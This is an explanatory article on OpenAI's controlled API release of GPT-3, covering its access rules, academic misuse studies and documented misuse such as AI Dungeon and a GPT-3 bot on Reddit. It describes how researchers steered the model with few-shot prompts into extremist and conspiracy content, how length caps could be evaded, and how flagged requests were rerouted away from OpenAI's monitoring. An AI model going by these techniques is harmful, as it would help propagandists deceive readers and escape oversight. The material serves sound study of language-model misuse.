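# OpenAI's controlled release of GPT-3 and its 2022 lessons on language model misuse

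## Why did OpenAI offer GPT-3 only through a controlled service?

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that takes a piece of text and continues it. On 11 June 2020, OpenAI, the American company that built it, began letting selected outsiders use it through an online service that the company could monitor and switch off. On 3 March 2022, OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which describes what the company learned from running the service. Miles Brundage of OpenAI's policy team and seven co-authors wrote it, hoping to help other developers deal with the misuse of deployed models.

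OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text, most of it from the web. The largest version has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights), more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 was unusual in how little a user had to do to give it a task. For example, a user could type an instruction to translate English into French, one worked example and the word "cheese", and expect the model to continue with "fromage". The same model could correct grammar, answer trivia questions and write fake news articles that readers mostly failed to tell from real ones.

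An application programming interface, or API, is a set procedure by which one program sends requests to another. Uber, for instance, uses the Google Maps API to put navigation into its app without seeing Google's navigation software. OpenAI's API worked the same way. Customers sent text to OpenAI, which ran GPT-3 on its own computers and sent back the continuation. The weights stayed on those computers, which matters because anyone who has the weights can run the model for any purpose, train it further to remove any safeguards its makers built in, and pass it on, and the makers cannot take it back.

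OpenAI had already tried to release a model cautiously, but others released similar models before it had finished. In February 2019 it published only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared the full one would help people spread disinformation. It planned to release larger versions in stages while it watched for abuse. Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, estimates that independent copies overtook this plan within four to seven months. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced the earliest copy in June, after about 200 hours of work and with about $43,000 worth of free Google computing. He decided not to release it, and it proved weaker than he had thought. Two graduate students at Brown University released theirs in August, and the software company Salesforce released a model slightly larger than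 GPT-2 in September. OpenAI published its own largest version in November. An OpenAI employee later told Shevlane that putting models behind an API followed up on "some unfinished business from GPT-2".

### Money, size and misuse

On the page announcing the service, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the model. First, the revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and hard to run that few besides big companies could have used them, whereas a hosted service would make them available to small companies too. Third, OpenAI felt it was "inherently safer" to start with a few users and widen access over time, because it was hard to predict how people would use GPT-3 and a published model could never be withdrawn. OpenAI gave these reasons early. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quoted the passage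 about misuse on launch day, and an unofficial copy of the page from 31 July, *OpenAI API* (2020), includes all three reasons.

GPT-3's size was a reason to offer it as a service, but not a reason to withhold the weights, since a company can rent out a model and publish it too. VentureBeat put the memory that GPT-3 needs at more than 350 gigabytes (two bytes for each of 175 billion parameters), and Leahy told Shevlane that the hardware to run it would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. For most people, an API was the only practical way to use the model. The remaining reasons for withholding the weights are money and control, which are hard to tell apart because a company that wants to charge for access and one that wants to prevent abuse will both refuse to hand out copies.

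OpenAI openly acknowledged that it wanted to make money from GPT-3. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, that he didn't think the company could succeed in its mission without such products, and he borrowed a line from Walt Disney about making money to make more movies.

According to an employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron (a pseudonym), the API began around January 2020 as an internal research tool. OpenAI learned more about its large models when more of its staff tried them, so a few researchers built a convenient way to use them. People then noticed that the tool might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and Cameron described "a slight incentive to try and make some money" and said that a product would help the relationship with Microsoft.

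Meanwhile, the research side was trying to keep GPT-3 quiet. Some staff worried about a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI with the breadth of human abilities, before anyone knew how to make it safe. They held the GPT-3 paper back for months, then released what Cameron called "just a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis, with no blog post.

Shevlane's witnesses had an interest in how the story sounds, and he discloses an interest of his own, having joined DeepMind, a rival laboratory under the same parent company as Google, in April 2022. He had finished the draft by then but later made additions in response to his examiners and supervisor. His account of the API's origin is fairly credible, partly because it doesn't especially flatter OpenAI and partly because the company later conceded much the same. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that when it first worked on GPT-3,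 it saw the model as "an internal research artifact rather than a production system", and so filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. Misuse prevention therefore shaped the service but was not the original reason for it.

Microsoft soon got separate access to GPT-3, while everyone else had to use the controlled service. On 22 September 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services, and that nothing would change for API customers. *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist*, a later report on the news site Voicebot, describes the licence as exclusive.

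### From the waiting list to the off switch

Prospective users first joined a waiting list. In July 2020, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* (2020), OpenAI was "drip-feeding" the software to selected applicants. OpenAI said at the time that it had vetted each user individually, and by late September it had received tens of thousands of applications. Academics could apply through a separate programme.

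Users with access had to follow rules about what they used GPT-3 for. At launch, OpenAI would cut off access for harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). By early 2022, Shevlane found, the list was much longer. It banned applications that post to social media or news sites, involve targeted advertising, classify people by demographic group, or deal with people in sensitive settings such as psychiatry and credit checks. It also banned anything deceptive, political or sexual.

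OpenAI seems to have introduced its production review, a check on each application before the public could use it, after the launch. The review does not appear in the launch-day coverage or in the 31 July copy of the page. It does appear in the version that OpenAI updated on 18 September 2020, with five questions: whether OpenAI currently supported this kind of use, how open-ended the application was, how risky it was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were.

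OpenAI singled out open-endedness as a key factor. An application that turns any prompt into any amount of text effectively gives its users GPT-3 without any of the other controls. Developers could narrow an application by capping the length of inputs and outputs, filtering content, keeping a person in the loop or confining it to one topic. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how a developer could confine a chatbot to mathematics questions. The developer's program places each incoming question beneath a few sample exchanges, including one in which a question about the 1996 US presidential election gets a polite refusal. Ideally, GPT-3 follows the pattern and refuses other off-topic questions in the same way. Because the whole prompt passes through OpenAI's computers, the company can check whether the developer still uses that template.

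OpenAI asked developers on its review form for a short video of each feature, including the response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input, and for details of length limits, customers and safeguards. It usually replied within two working days. Developers needed approval early because, according to Packt's *Going live*, part of a 2021 programming book, an application counted as live once more than five people saw its output, and a developer who launched without approval could lose access without warning. In the OpenAI forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer, jkane, asked whether safety mattered more than originality. An OpenAI employee confirmed that it did and said the company tried to give feedback to the applicants it turned down.

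It is hard to say how strict the review was. OpenAI dropped it in March 2023, and *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* credited better automated monitoring for the change. The company also said that the overwhelming majority of applications had passed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*. That pass rate could mean that the review caught very little, or that it worked as a deterrent, with developers reading the guidelines and trimming their plans before they applied.

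OpenAI also gave each user a quota of tokens, the fragments of words that GPT-3 processes, and users had to apply to raise it. It limited the rate of requests to curb spam and misleading content, though it found that customers also used these limits to control their bills. Quotas made GPT-3 harder to copy, too, since someone with enough of its output could train an imitation. Seeing the probabilities that GPT-3 assigns to each possible next token makes this easier, which is presumably why the API, as Shevlane notes, showed only the top five by default.

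By March 2021, the service was generating 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 applications, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). That was far too much for people to read, so the company built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, starting with those it feared, such as political content. Staff also tried out customers' products through test accounts. This monitoring picked up sexual stories about children in the game AI Dungeon in 2021, but it had trouble catching misuse that looked innocent. In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, a Berkeley student without access to GPT-3, had a doctoral student run his prompts and posted the results as self-help blogs for about two weeks. One reached the top of the forum Hacker News. Porr ended the experiment himself, without any intervention from OpenAI. He pointed out to Shevlane that the posts themselves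 looked like a permitted use, and that OpenAI couldn't see that he was deceiving readers by publishing them without a label.

OpenAI could enforce these controls by ending a developer's access. In July, its stated ground for doing so was physical or mental harm to people. In September, it added uses intended to cause harm, even if none resulted, and applications with too few guardrails against misuse by their users, so a developer could lose access for carelessness as well as malice.

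On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries, citing progress with safeguards such as models that followed instructions better and a free content filter. Production applications still needed approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). The article also quotes Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president for products and partnerships, as saying that the rate of misuse the company had identified was "really, really low". That rate excludes any misuse OpenAI had failed to notice. On the same day the company confirmed a ban on adult content, because its systems could not reliably tell harmful from acceptable uses. Concern for its reputation may explain the ban as well as concern for safety, but either way this control clearly lost OpenAI customers.

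### What the API could and couldn't control

Shevlane calls the arrangement structured access, meaning that people can use a model within limits without learning enough to rebuild or alter it. Publishing a model's weights gives people both the tool and the information it contains, while an API only lets them use the tool.

The argument for offering GPT-3 through an API was that the same model serves good and bad purposes, and nobody can remove only the bad ones from a released file. Microsoft researchers had tried to limit misuse of their chatbot DialoGPT by releasing it without the last piece of code needed to produce replies. Users couldn't use the model without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for anything. Staged release had a similar fault, since the smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at almost everything, including harmless uses. Through an API, OpenAI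 could judge each application separately, allowing one that extracts keywords, forbidding one that writes spam, and considering social media posts case by case.

A controlled service also let OpenAI change its rules after release. The effects of an invention become clear only after it has spread too far for anyone to control, a problem scholars of technology call the Collingridge dilemma. OpenAI could not take back any version of GPT-2 once it was released, but it could offer the largest GPT-3 model to a few people straight away, see what they did, and then tighten or loosen the rules. Shevlane acknowledges that reversals are harder in practice, because banning something that customers have built a business on hurts those customers, which gives OpenAI a reason to avoid it.

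These are good arguments about direct misuse of GPT-3, but they address the other effects of building it much less well. For example, the API undid the plan to keep GPT-3 quiet. Google searches for the name peaked in the week of 19 to 25 July 2020, when early users were posting their experiments online, nearly two months after the dull paper came out. Several safety researchers left OpenAI late that year, and onlookers guessed that the commercial turn was the cause, though the researchers had not publicly criticised the company when Shevlane wrote. The harm from the publicity hardly matters if the concern is spam, but it matters a lot if the main danger is a race between laboratories.

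The API gave OpenAI close control over the model but not over the ideas in the GPT-3 paper, which showed every well-funded laboratory that making a language model much bigger made it much better. Leahy thought that 99.9% of the damage was done at the moment of publication. The percentage may be only a figure of speech, but the objection is serious, because groups at Huawei, DeepMind and elsewhere did go on to build models of the same kind.

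Controlled access also let a company with something to sell decide which uses of a powerful technology were acceptable. OpenAI wrote the rules for GPT-3, judged the applications and collected the fees. Shevlane replies that open weights would give each person the freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it, a useful distinction that people who talk about "democratising" AI often miss. Shevlane also says that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, but this was a proposal and not how access to GPT-3 worked.

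These controls would also last only as long as nobody published a comparable model. Building one was expensive. VentureBeat reported an estimate of more than $12 million for training GPT-3, and engineers also had to spread a single model across many machines. Other companies could manage that, but the early ones either kept their models private, as DeepMind did, or sold access under rules much like OpenAI's, as Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel did. Shevlane found that AI21's terms of use linked the company's own name to OpenAI's charter in many places, evidently by mistake. OpenAI's controls could work without a monopoly as long as everyone with such a model guarded it.

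The people who wanted an open copy had less money. Leahy, who had not released his version of GPT-2, was now a leading member of EleutherAI, a loose collective that wanted researchers without big budgets to be able to study how such models work inside. Google's free computing was not enough for a model of GPT-3's size, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a Bitcoin-mining company that was moving into cloud computing, offered hardware in return for help testing it, but the global chip shortage delayed deliveries. EleutherAI released a model with 6 billion parameters in the summer of 2021 and one with 20 billion, about a ninth of GPT-3's size, in February 2022.

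Cameron had expected the barrier to last "a year, at best", but it lasted about two. In May 2022, two months after OpenAI published its lessons, Meta announced OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size whose weights it gave to researchers on request. In July the international BigScience project released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that anyone could download. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese. They far surpass GPT-3 and trail the strongest closed models by some months.

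## What could outside researchers learn through the service?

OpenAI's academic access programme let researchers use the API for free. The application form, which Shevlane quotes, invited work in five areas: fairness and representation, robustness, misuse potential, interdisciplinary research, and "model exploration", which meant looking for abilities OpenAI had not yet found. Applicants could also propose other topics.

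By September 2020, the programme had tens of thousands of applicants but had admitted only "a very limited number" of researchers, according to *OpenAI API*. OpenAI was giving priority to proposals on fairness and representation. It already had results from three partners: the Middlebury Institute (a graduate school of international studies), the University of Washington, and the Allen Institute for AI (in Seattle).

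Cameron, an OpenAI employee, told Shevlane that the programme had since taken in more than 15 universities, some with a senior academic overseeing ten projects. Other researchers got access informally. One complained on Twitter that everybody else seemed to have access, and thanked OpenAI's chief technology officer the next day. Shevlane got his own access after asking the company for an interview. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) lists "who gets access and why?" among the open questions from a workshop on GPT-3 that OpenAI, Stanford and others attended in October 2020. The question lapsed for most academics when the waiting list ended in November 2021, but not for those in China or Russia, which were not among the 152 countries where the API worked in March 2022.

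### Four early studies

At Middlebury, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) tested whether extremists could use GPT-3 to write propaganda. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, they credit the academic programme with making their project possible. Their centre had earlier trained GPT-2 on killers' manifestos for 10 to 12 hours, after which it could write only in that style. With GPT-3, they only had to put a few examples in the prompt. When they asked without examples whether the figure behind the QAnon conspiracy theory was a military intelligence official, GPT-3 answered that there was no evidence for it, but it answered yes after they supplied three questions with a believer's answers. It also continued threads from a defunct neo-Nazi forum and wrote antisemitic comments in Russian from English descriptions.

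McGuffie and Newhouse took their samples from the first or second attempt at each prompt, so these were not rare successes. But they did not measure how often GPT-3 produced usable propaganda, and they left a survey of readers for later work. Their paper is good evidence that GPT-3 could easily write this material, but weak evidence that it would radicalise anyone. They called OpenAI's safeguards strong and worried more about copies of GPT-3 that had none, although their experiments did not test whether OpenAI would catch someone producing such material.

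*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often language models produce toxic text, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to drive people out of a discussion. The researchers, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, also thank the academic programme for access. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had five language models continue the first half 25 times. An automatic detector called Perspective API then scored the results for toxicity. In 25 tries, GPT-3 had a 50% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation when the opening was harmless, and an 87% chance when the opening was itself toxic. The figures for the smallest GPT-2, which had less than a thousandth as many parameters, were 48% and 88%, so the increase in size had made almost no difference. The detector tends to overrate the toxicity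 of harmless text that mentions a minority, such as "I'm a gay man".

The best-known of the four, *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021), is about religion. It names no access programme and mentions only that OpenAI had released the API to select researchers and developers. The researchers gave GPT-3 the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations were violent. With "Christians" the share was around 15%. When they asked GPT-3 to complete an analogy, it matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time. Putting a compliment before the prompt reduced the violent share, to 20% with the six best adjectives. "Calm" had little effect, but "hard-working" and "luxurious" had a large one, apparently because they changed the subject.

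Abid and colleagues counted a continuation as violent if it contained a word from a list, even as part of a longer word. The list includes "shot" and "ax", so a story in their appendix in which two Muslims order "two shots of vodka" would count as violent. However, they used the same list for every religion, and such errors could hardly produce a gap of 50 percentage points.

Others then tested whether OpenAI's later training had fixed the problem. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, repeated the experiment on InstructGPT, the versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. They got few violent continuations at first, but the bias returned when they used common Muslim names in the prompts. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (2023) found that the improvement in InstructGPT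 was shallow and had largely faded in ChatGPT. Newer models also show the problem. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *MIRAGE*, gave six current models simulated decisions on matters such as loans and hiring, and found gaps of 9 to 22 percentage points between Muslims and non-Muslims with identical evidence.

The fourth study came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Its researchers had free access to GPT-3, though they don't say through which programme. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) tested GPT-3 on six tasks from real disinformation campaigns. It was best at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little help. For harder tasks, the researchers paired it with a person who wrote the prompts and picked the best results. After survey respondents read five short messages made this way,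 the percentage who opposed sanctions on China doubled. IFLScience's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* gives the sample as 1,171 Americans.

Because people chose the messages, the survey measured what a propagandist with GPT-3 could do, which is probably the right thing to measure. CSET considered its results a low-end estimate, since a government would have more money and fewer scruples. *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?*, a later preregistered experiment, supports the survey's main finding. It compared articles by GPT-3 with articles by foreign propagandists and found GPT-3's highly persuasive. When a fluent English speaker edited the prompts or selected the output, GPT-3's articles were sometimes as persuasive as the originals.

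Outsiders also taught OpenAI about its own model. Cameron said the company's researchers had tried to get GPT-3 to write software, and that users then got much better code from it just by designing better prompts.

### What the API kept out of reach

BigScience, which later released the open model BLOOM, complained that many academic organisations could not access models like GPT-3, and that those with access still lacked the training data and the checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of its training). It argued that without these, researchers could not answer many important questions about bias, capabilities and limitations. Shevlane thinks the API was a better research tool than this criticism suggests, but he found five things that researchers could not do with it.

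Cost limited how many experiments outside researchers could run. Frankie, a pseudonymous language researcher, described a student who had to work out which experiments she could afford on the largest model. One group on the academic programme was briefly the API's third-biggest customer, and OpenAI had to explain, with some embarrassment, how much the group's free experiments were costing. The RealToxicityPrompts test generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 100,000 prompts, or up to 50 million tokens in total. That would cost about $1,000 at the last price listed for the largest GPT-3 model in *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models.

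Outside researchers also couldn't examine the inside of the model. Connor Leahy told Shevlane about an experiment EleutherAI ran on its own models, training a classifier to detect qualities such as rudeness from the activity in a single layer of the network. The classifier worked better on deeper layers, but its performance collapsed at the last one. Nobody could repeat this on GPT-3 through the API because it returned only text and a few probabilities. Abid and colleagues couldn't look for bias in GPT-3's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents words, as earlier researchers had done with other models, so they prompted it for analogies instead.

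Researchers could eventually fine-tune GPT-3 on their own examples, with OpenAI running the training on its computers. They could not make more precise changes, such as altering the weights of neurons that seem to perform a particular task to see if the model gets worse at it. Gehman and colleagues tested ways of reducing toxicity on GPT-2, whose weights were public. One of the best methods, which would not have worked through the API, adjusts the model's internal activity while it writes. It cut the chance of a toxic continuation from a harmless opening from 48% to 17%.

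Outsiders also could not search GPT-3's training data. Jan, another of Shevlane's interviewees, pointed out that people were excited about GPT-3 because it seemed to do new things, but without the data nobody could check whether its answers were already on the internet. Gehman and colleagues were able to examine GPT-2's training data, and estimated that 4.3% of the documents were toxic. They also traced at least 40,000 documents to links on a pro-Trump forum that Reddit had restricted.

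Finally, the API offered only finished models, so outsiders could not study the order in which GPT-3 had learned grammar and arithmetic. DeepMind researchers had done this kind of study on AlphaZero, a chess program. They compared versions from different stages of training and found that it learned what the pieces were worth before it learned basic openings.

Robin, also a pseudonym, told Shevlane that these restrictions limited research less than they appeared to. Researchers who study models' internal activity could still learn a lot from small models they could download, and much other work needed only the model's text output. Shevlane lists studies of GPT-3's mathematics, its truthfulness and why some prompts work better than others, all done through the API. Robin's argument is fair for research on internal activity but weak for research on training data, because researchers can't use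 a smaller model's data to check whether GPT-3 copied a particular answer. Most of the limits were also OpenAI's choice. Shevlane suggests that it could have offered checkpoints through the API, or let researchers search the data without downloading it.

He also has a complaint that open weights would not have fixed. OpenAI knew which applications people were building on GPT-3 and could have published what kinds there were and how much of the traffic each accounted for, but it only advertised a few of them. Outside researchers therefore started from the fact that GPT-3 writes text, imagined how text could do harm, and tested whether GPT-3 could produce that kind. All four studies above follow this pattern. Yet many announced applications were not really about writing. Some used GPT-3 to sort search results, and a list of the dangers of machine-written text is of little use in assessing those.

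### Repeating a study after the model has gone

Nobody can now repeat the four studies on the model they tested. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024, a date it had announced six months earlier in *GPT-4 API general availability*. It automatically switched programs that used the largest model, davinci, to a replacement called davinci-002. Anyone who then reran an old davinci experiment with the same code would have tested a different model, perhaps without noticing. OpenAI later scheduled davinci-002 to shut down on 28 September 2026.

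Researchers had already experienced this with Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. On a Monday in March 2023, the company announced that it would withdraw Codex that Thursday. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. After protests, OpenAI offered continued access to researchers it approved, but only "for a limited period of time".

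How much this matters depends on what a study claimed. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that a closed model can prove that something is possible, but that measuring how a model behaves requires a fixed version that others can retest. By that standard, McGuffie and Newhouse's central finding still holds, since their samples prove that GPT-3 could write extremist text. Readers can no longer retest Abid and colleagues' 66% figure and must take it on trust. Gehman and colleagues' numbers have a second weakness, because the toxicity detector also changes. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) warns against comparing scores from different dates because the detector's operators frequently retrain it.

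### The programme today

OpenAI now runs a Researcher Access Program, which offers up to $1,000 of API credit. That is roughly the cost of the RealToxicityPrompts run on the old davinci model, although prices have since fallen a lot. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year. The credit expires after 12 months, and researchers who use it up can apply again. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to a university, another research organisation or a non-profit that does research, and must live in a country that the API serves.

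In 2020 the programme gave academics access they could not buy. Today's grant is a discount on models that any customer can use, and OpenAI is especially interested in applicants with little money. OpenAI has also dropped model exploration from its list of topics, where it still appeared in the *Sharing & publication policy* from the years in between, and added alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals people want), societal impact and interpretability to the other four. Interpretability is an odd thing to fund with API credit, because OpenAI asks how its models work "mechanistically", and this is the one kind of research for which Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model no use at all.

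In 2022, new researchers could fine-tune GPT-3. Since May 2026, OpenAI has not let organisations start fine-tuning through its self-serve platform if they had never done so before, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from existing customers. People who study misuse must still follow the ordinary usage policies. If their experiments get them suspended, OpenAI tells them to appeal through its help centre.

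## What misuse appeared, and how did it differ from what OpenAI expected?

OpenAI mainly expected propaganda. It had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018, especially influence operations, which are organised, deceptive attempts to sway public opinion. Its API rules and the systems that enforced them initially targeted dangers such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. Cameron, the OpenAI employee, told Shevlane that the company's political classifier was the kind of tool it would need to detect whether someone was using GPT-3 for propaganda in a US presidential election.

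By March 2022, OpenAI had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3, for purposes that went far beyond disinformation. It had not anticipated some of these uses, and had not expected others to be so common. Its two examples were spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

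OpenAI did not say how many of the hundreds of actors fell into each category, or how many were running influence operations. It also did not say when or how it caught them, or whether an "actor" was a single user or a company with thousands of users. It did not estimate how many it had missed, though it asked what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect.

The missing counts matter because the finding is largely about proportions. OpenAI already knew spam was a risk. Shevlane lists it among the dangers the company had discussed for GPT-2, along with social media bots and catfishing (luring people with a fake identity), and OpenAI banned spam from the API on the first day. The finding must be that there was more spam than expected, and readers can't check that without the counts.

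### The limit on length

OpenAI's most specific example of a wrong forecast is its expectation that long text would be a main danger. In earlier influence operations, people had written long misleading articles by hand. A model that could write such articles would save them much of the work, so OpenAI capped how much GPT-3 could write at once. OpenAI later ran a pilot with a few customers to find out when it could safely allow longer text. The pilot suggested that the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts could be the greater risk, because they can amplify misleading content or draw more engagement to it.

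OpenAI published no figures from the pilot. The pilot included only a few customers, and OpenAI knew who they were, so propagandists are unlikely to have been among them. The result is therefore decent evidence that length caps don't prevent ordinary rule-breaking, but it provides little evidence about influence operations. A determined user could also get around a cap by feeding GPT-3's output back in. The pilot could hardly have tested the separate belief about short posts. That belief has better support from CSET's study, where GPT-3 did best at writing many short messages on one theme.

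### AI Dungeon

The best-documented misuse of GPT-3, which is missing from OpenAI's examples, occurred in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the Utah start-up Latitude. The player types an action, and a language model writes what happens next. The game launched in December 2019 with GPT-2 and added GPT-3 in July 2020. According to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI promoted the game in its marketing and exempted Latitude from the filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content that most customers had to use.

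WIRED reported that in April 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI revealed that some players were getting Latitude's game AI Dungeon to produce sexual content involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude gives a different account in its help page *OpenAI and Filters*, saying that it noticed in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories and then approached OpenAI.

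Both accounts could be true, since Latitude could see what players published while OpenAI could scan the text that passed through its API. Each account also makes the company that gave it look good. Long before either date, in the game's early months, some players had begun posting warnings that it sometimes produced such content. Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton had also acknowledged a wider problem with unwanted sexual themes within days of the launch. OpenAI's monitoring detected such content about nine months after the game began using GPT-3.

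Latitude says that OpenAI responded by changing its content policy to prohibit this material. Steven Adler, who joined OpenAI in December 2020 to manage product safety, also remembers gaps in its rules. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he said that the company had no content policy when he arrived. It had rules about what customers could use the API for, which prohibited illegal surveillance, for example, but it was still deciding which erotica and racially violent content to allow.

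Latitude could either adopt OpenAI's filter, which it considered too strict for a game full of fantasy violence, or build its own very quickly. It built its own, and now admits that it did a bad job. Players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without a warning. The filter banned some people by mistake, and Latitude's staff read private stories that the filter had flagged, which many players saw as an invasion of privacy.

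Some players also lost their accounts over text the model had written. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune its model. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then concluded that OpenAI's base model contained such material too. OpenAI's phrase "actors attempting to misuse GPT-3" does not describe these players well, because the fault was partly in the product.

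Latitude ended manual review in August 2021 and agreed to a new arrangement with OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* says that when a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would send the request to Latitude's own models instead of blocking it. Players got fewer false alarms, and Latitude's content rules still applied. But GPT-3 no longer handled the flagged requests, so any misuse among them would have been harder for OpenAI to see.

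Adler described the episode in an October 2025 New York Times essay, *I Led Product Safety at OpenAI. Don't Trust Its Claims About "Erotica."* (republished by DT Next as *Moral hazard*). He writes that one analysis found more than 30 percent of players' conversations "explicitly lewd". He doesn't say who did the analysis, but the figure resembles one in WIRED's 2021 report. In that report, a player who had found a security flaw in the game said he had downloaded several hundred thousand stories from four days in April. He found that 31% of a sample of 188,000 contained words suggesting sexually explicit content.

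If Adler means the same analysis, the figure came from an outsider's word count, not from OpenAI's monitoring. It is also a poor measure of misuse, because Latitude allowed sexual content about consenting adults. Still, it suggests that OpenAI was far from predicting how people would use GPT-3. The company had prepared for political propaganda, but nearly a third of the stories in one of its showcase applications may have been sexual.

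OpenAI debated erotic uses for months before banning them. Adler agrees with the company's stated reason, that it lacked the tools to police them. Another reason, he says, was that some users formed intense emotional attachments to chatbots, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems. OpenAI's March 2022 post, which Adler co-wrote, does not mention this second reason. He wrote the essay to oppose OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for verified adults, after several suicides involving chatbot users, so hindsight may have shaped his emphasis. But in the interview some months earlier, he had listed AI companions among OpenAI's early debates.

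### Misuse that looks like ordinary writing

A monitoring system could find the content in AI Dungeon by its wording, but Liam Porr's self-help blog, the student experiment from the summer of 2020, contained no such telltale words. For each post, Porr wrote a title, a short summary and the first couple of sentences, then chose one of five to ten continuations by GPT-3 and edited it very lightly. He published about one post a day. The blog drew tens of thousands of views and dozens of subscribers, according to MultiLingual's *The GPT-3 AI Language Model Might Be on Your Newsfeed*.

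TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) criticized many news stories for misrepresenting GPT-3's abilities. Porr's experiment is weak evidence of how well GPT-3 wrote, because he supplied the openings and discarded most of the results. It is better evidence about whether readers can detect AI-written text, since the posts were deceptive only because they weren't labeled as AI-written. Alexis, another of Shevlane's pseudonymous interviewees, thought it would be easy to pose as a researcher studying fake news and secretly run "a fake news factory on the side" from the same account.

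That autumn, outsiders caught a GPT-3 bot on Reddit. Its account, thegentlemetre, had been posting about once a minute on AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million users. Many of its posts were harmless, such as a story about a colony of people living in lift shafts, but others promoted conspiracy theories. When someone asked formerly suicidal people for advice, the bot wrote that its parents and teachers had helped it through. That reply had 157 upvotes and some heartfelt responses when The Next Web described the case in *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020). Cuthbertson (2020) reported in *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* that the bot also posted on a science forum and went unnoticed for more than a week.

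The writer Philip Winston grew suspicious of the account's speed. Another Reddit user thought the posts resembled the output of Philosopher AI, an app that ran on GPT-3, and told its developer, Murat Ayfer. Ayfer confirmed the match, said that his bot detection seemed to be broken, and apparently shut the bot out. Whoever ran the bot seems to have taken the text from Ayfer's app, so they didn't need an OpenAI account. The requests would probably have looked like ordinary Philosopher AI traffic in OpenAI's records, but Reddit's users could see that one account was writing long answers every minute.

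Neither case seems to have been an influence operation, but a real one could look much the same to OpenAI, which weakens the March 2022 finding. An advertisement for a dubious medicine names the medicine, and racist role-play is usually recognisable as racist, so a classifier has a fair chance of catching both. A propagandist's comment about sanctions reads like anyone else's opinion. A classifier can flag it as political but can't detect whether the person behind it is lying about who they are. If OpenAI caught a larger share of the spammers than of the propagandists, its cases would overstate how common spam was relative to propaganda.

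### What OpenAI published later

In March 2022 OpenAI said it was "actively exploring opportunities to share statistics on safety incidents this year", but it doesn't seem to have published any that year. OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* dates the company's public threat reporting to February 2024, and its threat reports since then have been mostly case studies.

According to the October 2025 report, OpenAI had "disrupted and reported" over 40 networks. This is probably a small selection, because OpenAI had already stopped hundreds of actors by March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, though, since one network can include many accounts. OpenAI published the next report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, in February 2026. The case studies in these two reports are sorted by type below.

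| Type of case | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covert influence | 2 | 4 |
| Malware and phishing | 3 | 0 |
| Scams | 1 | 2 |
| Surveillance or targeting of people | 1 | 1 |
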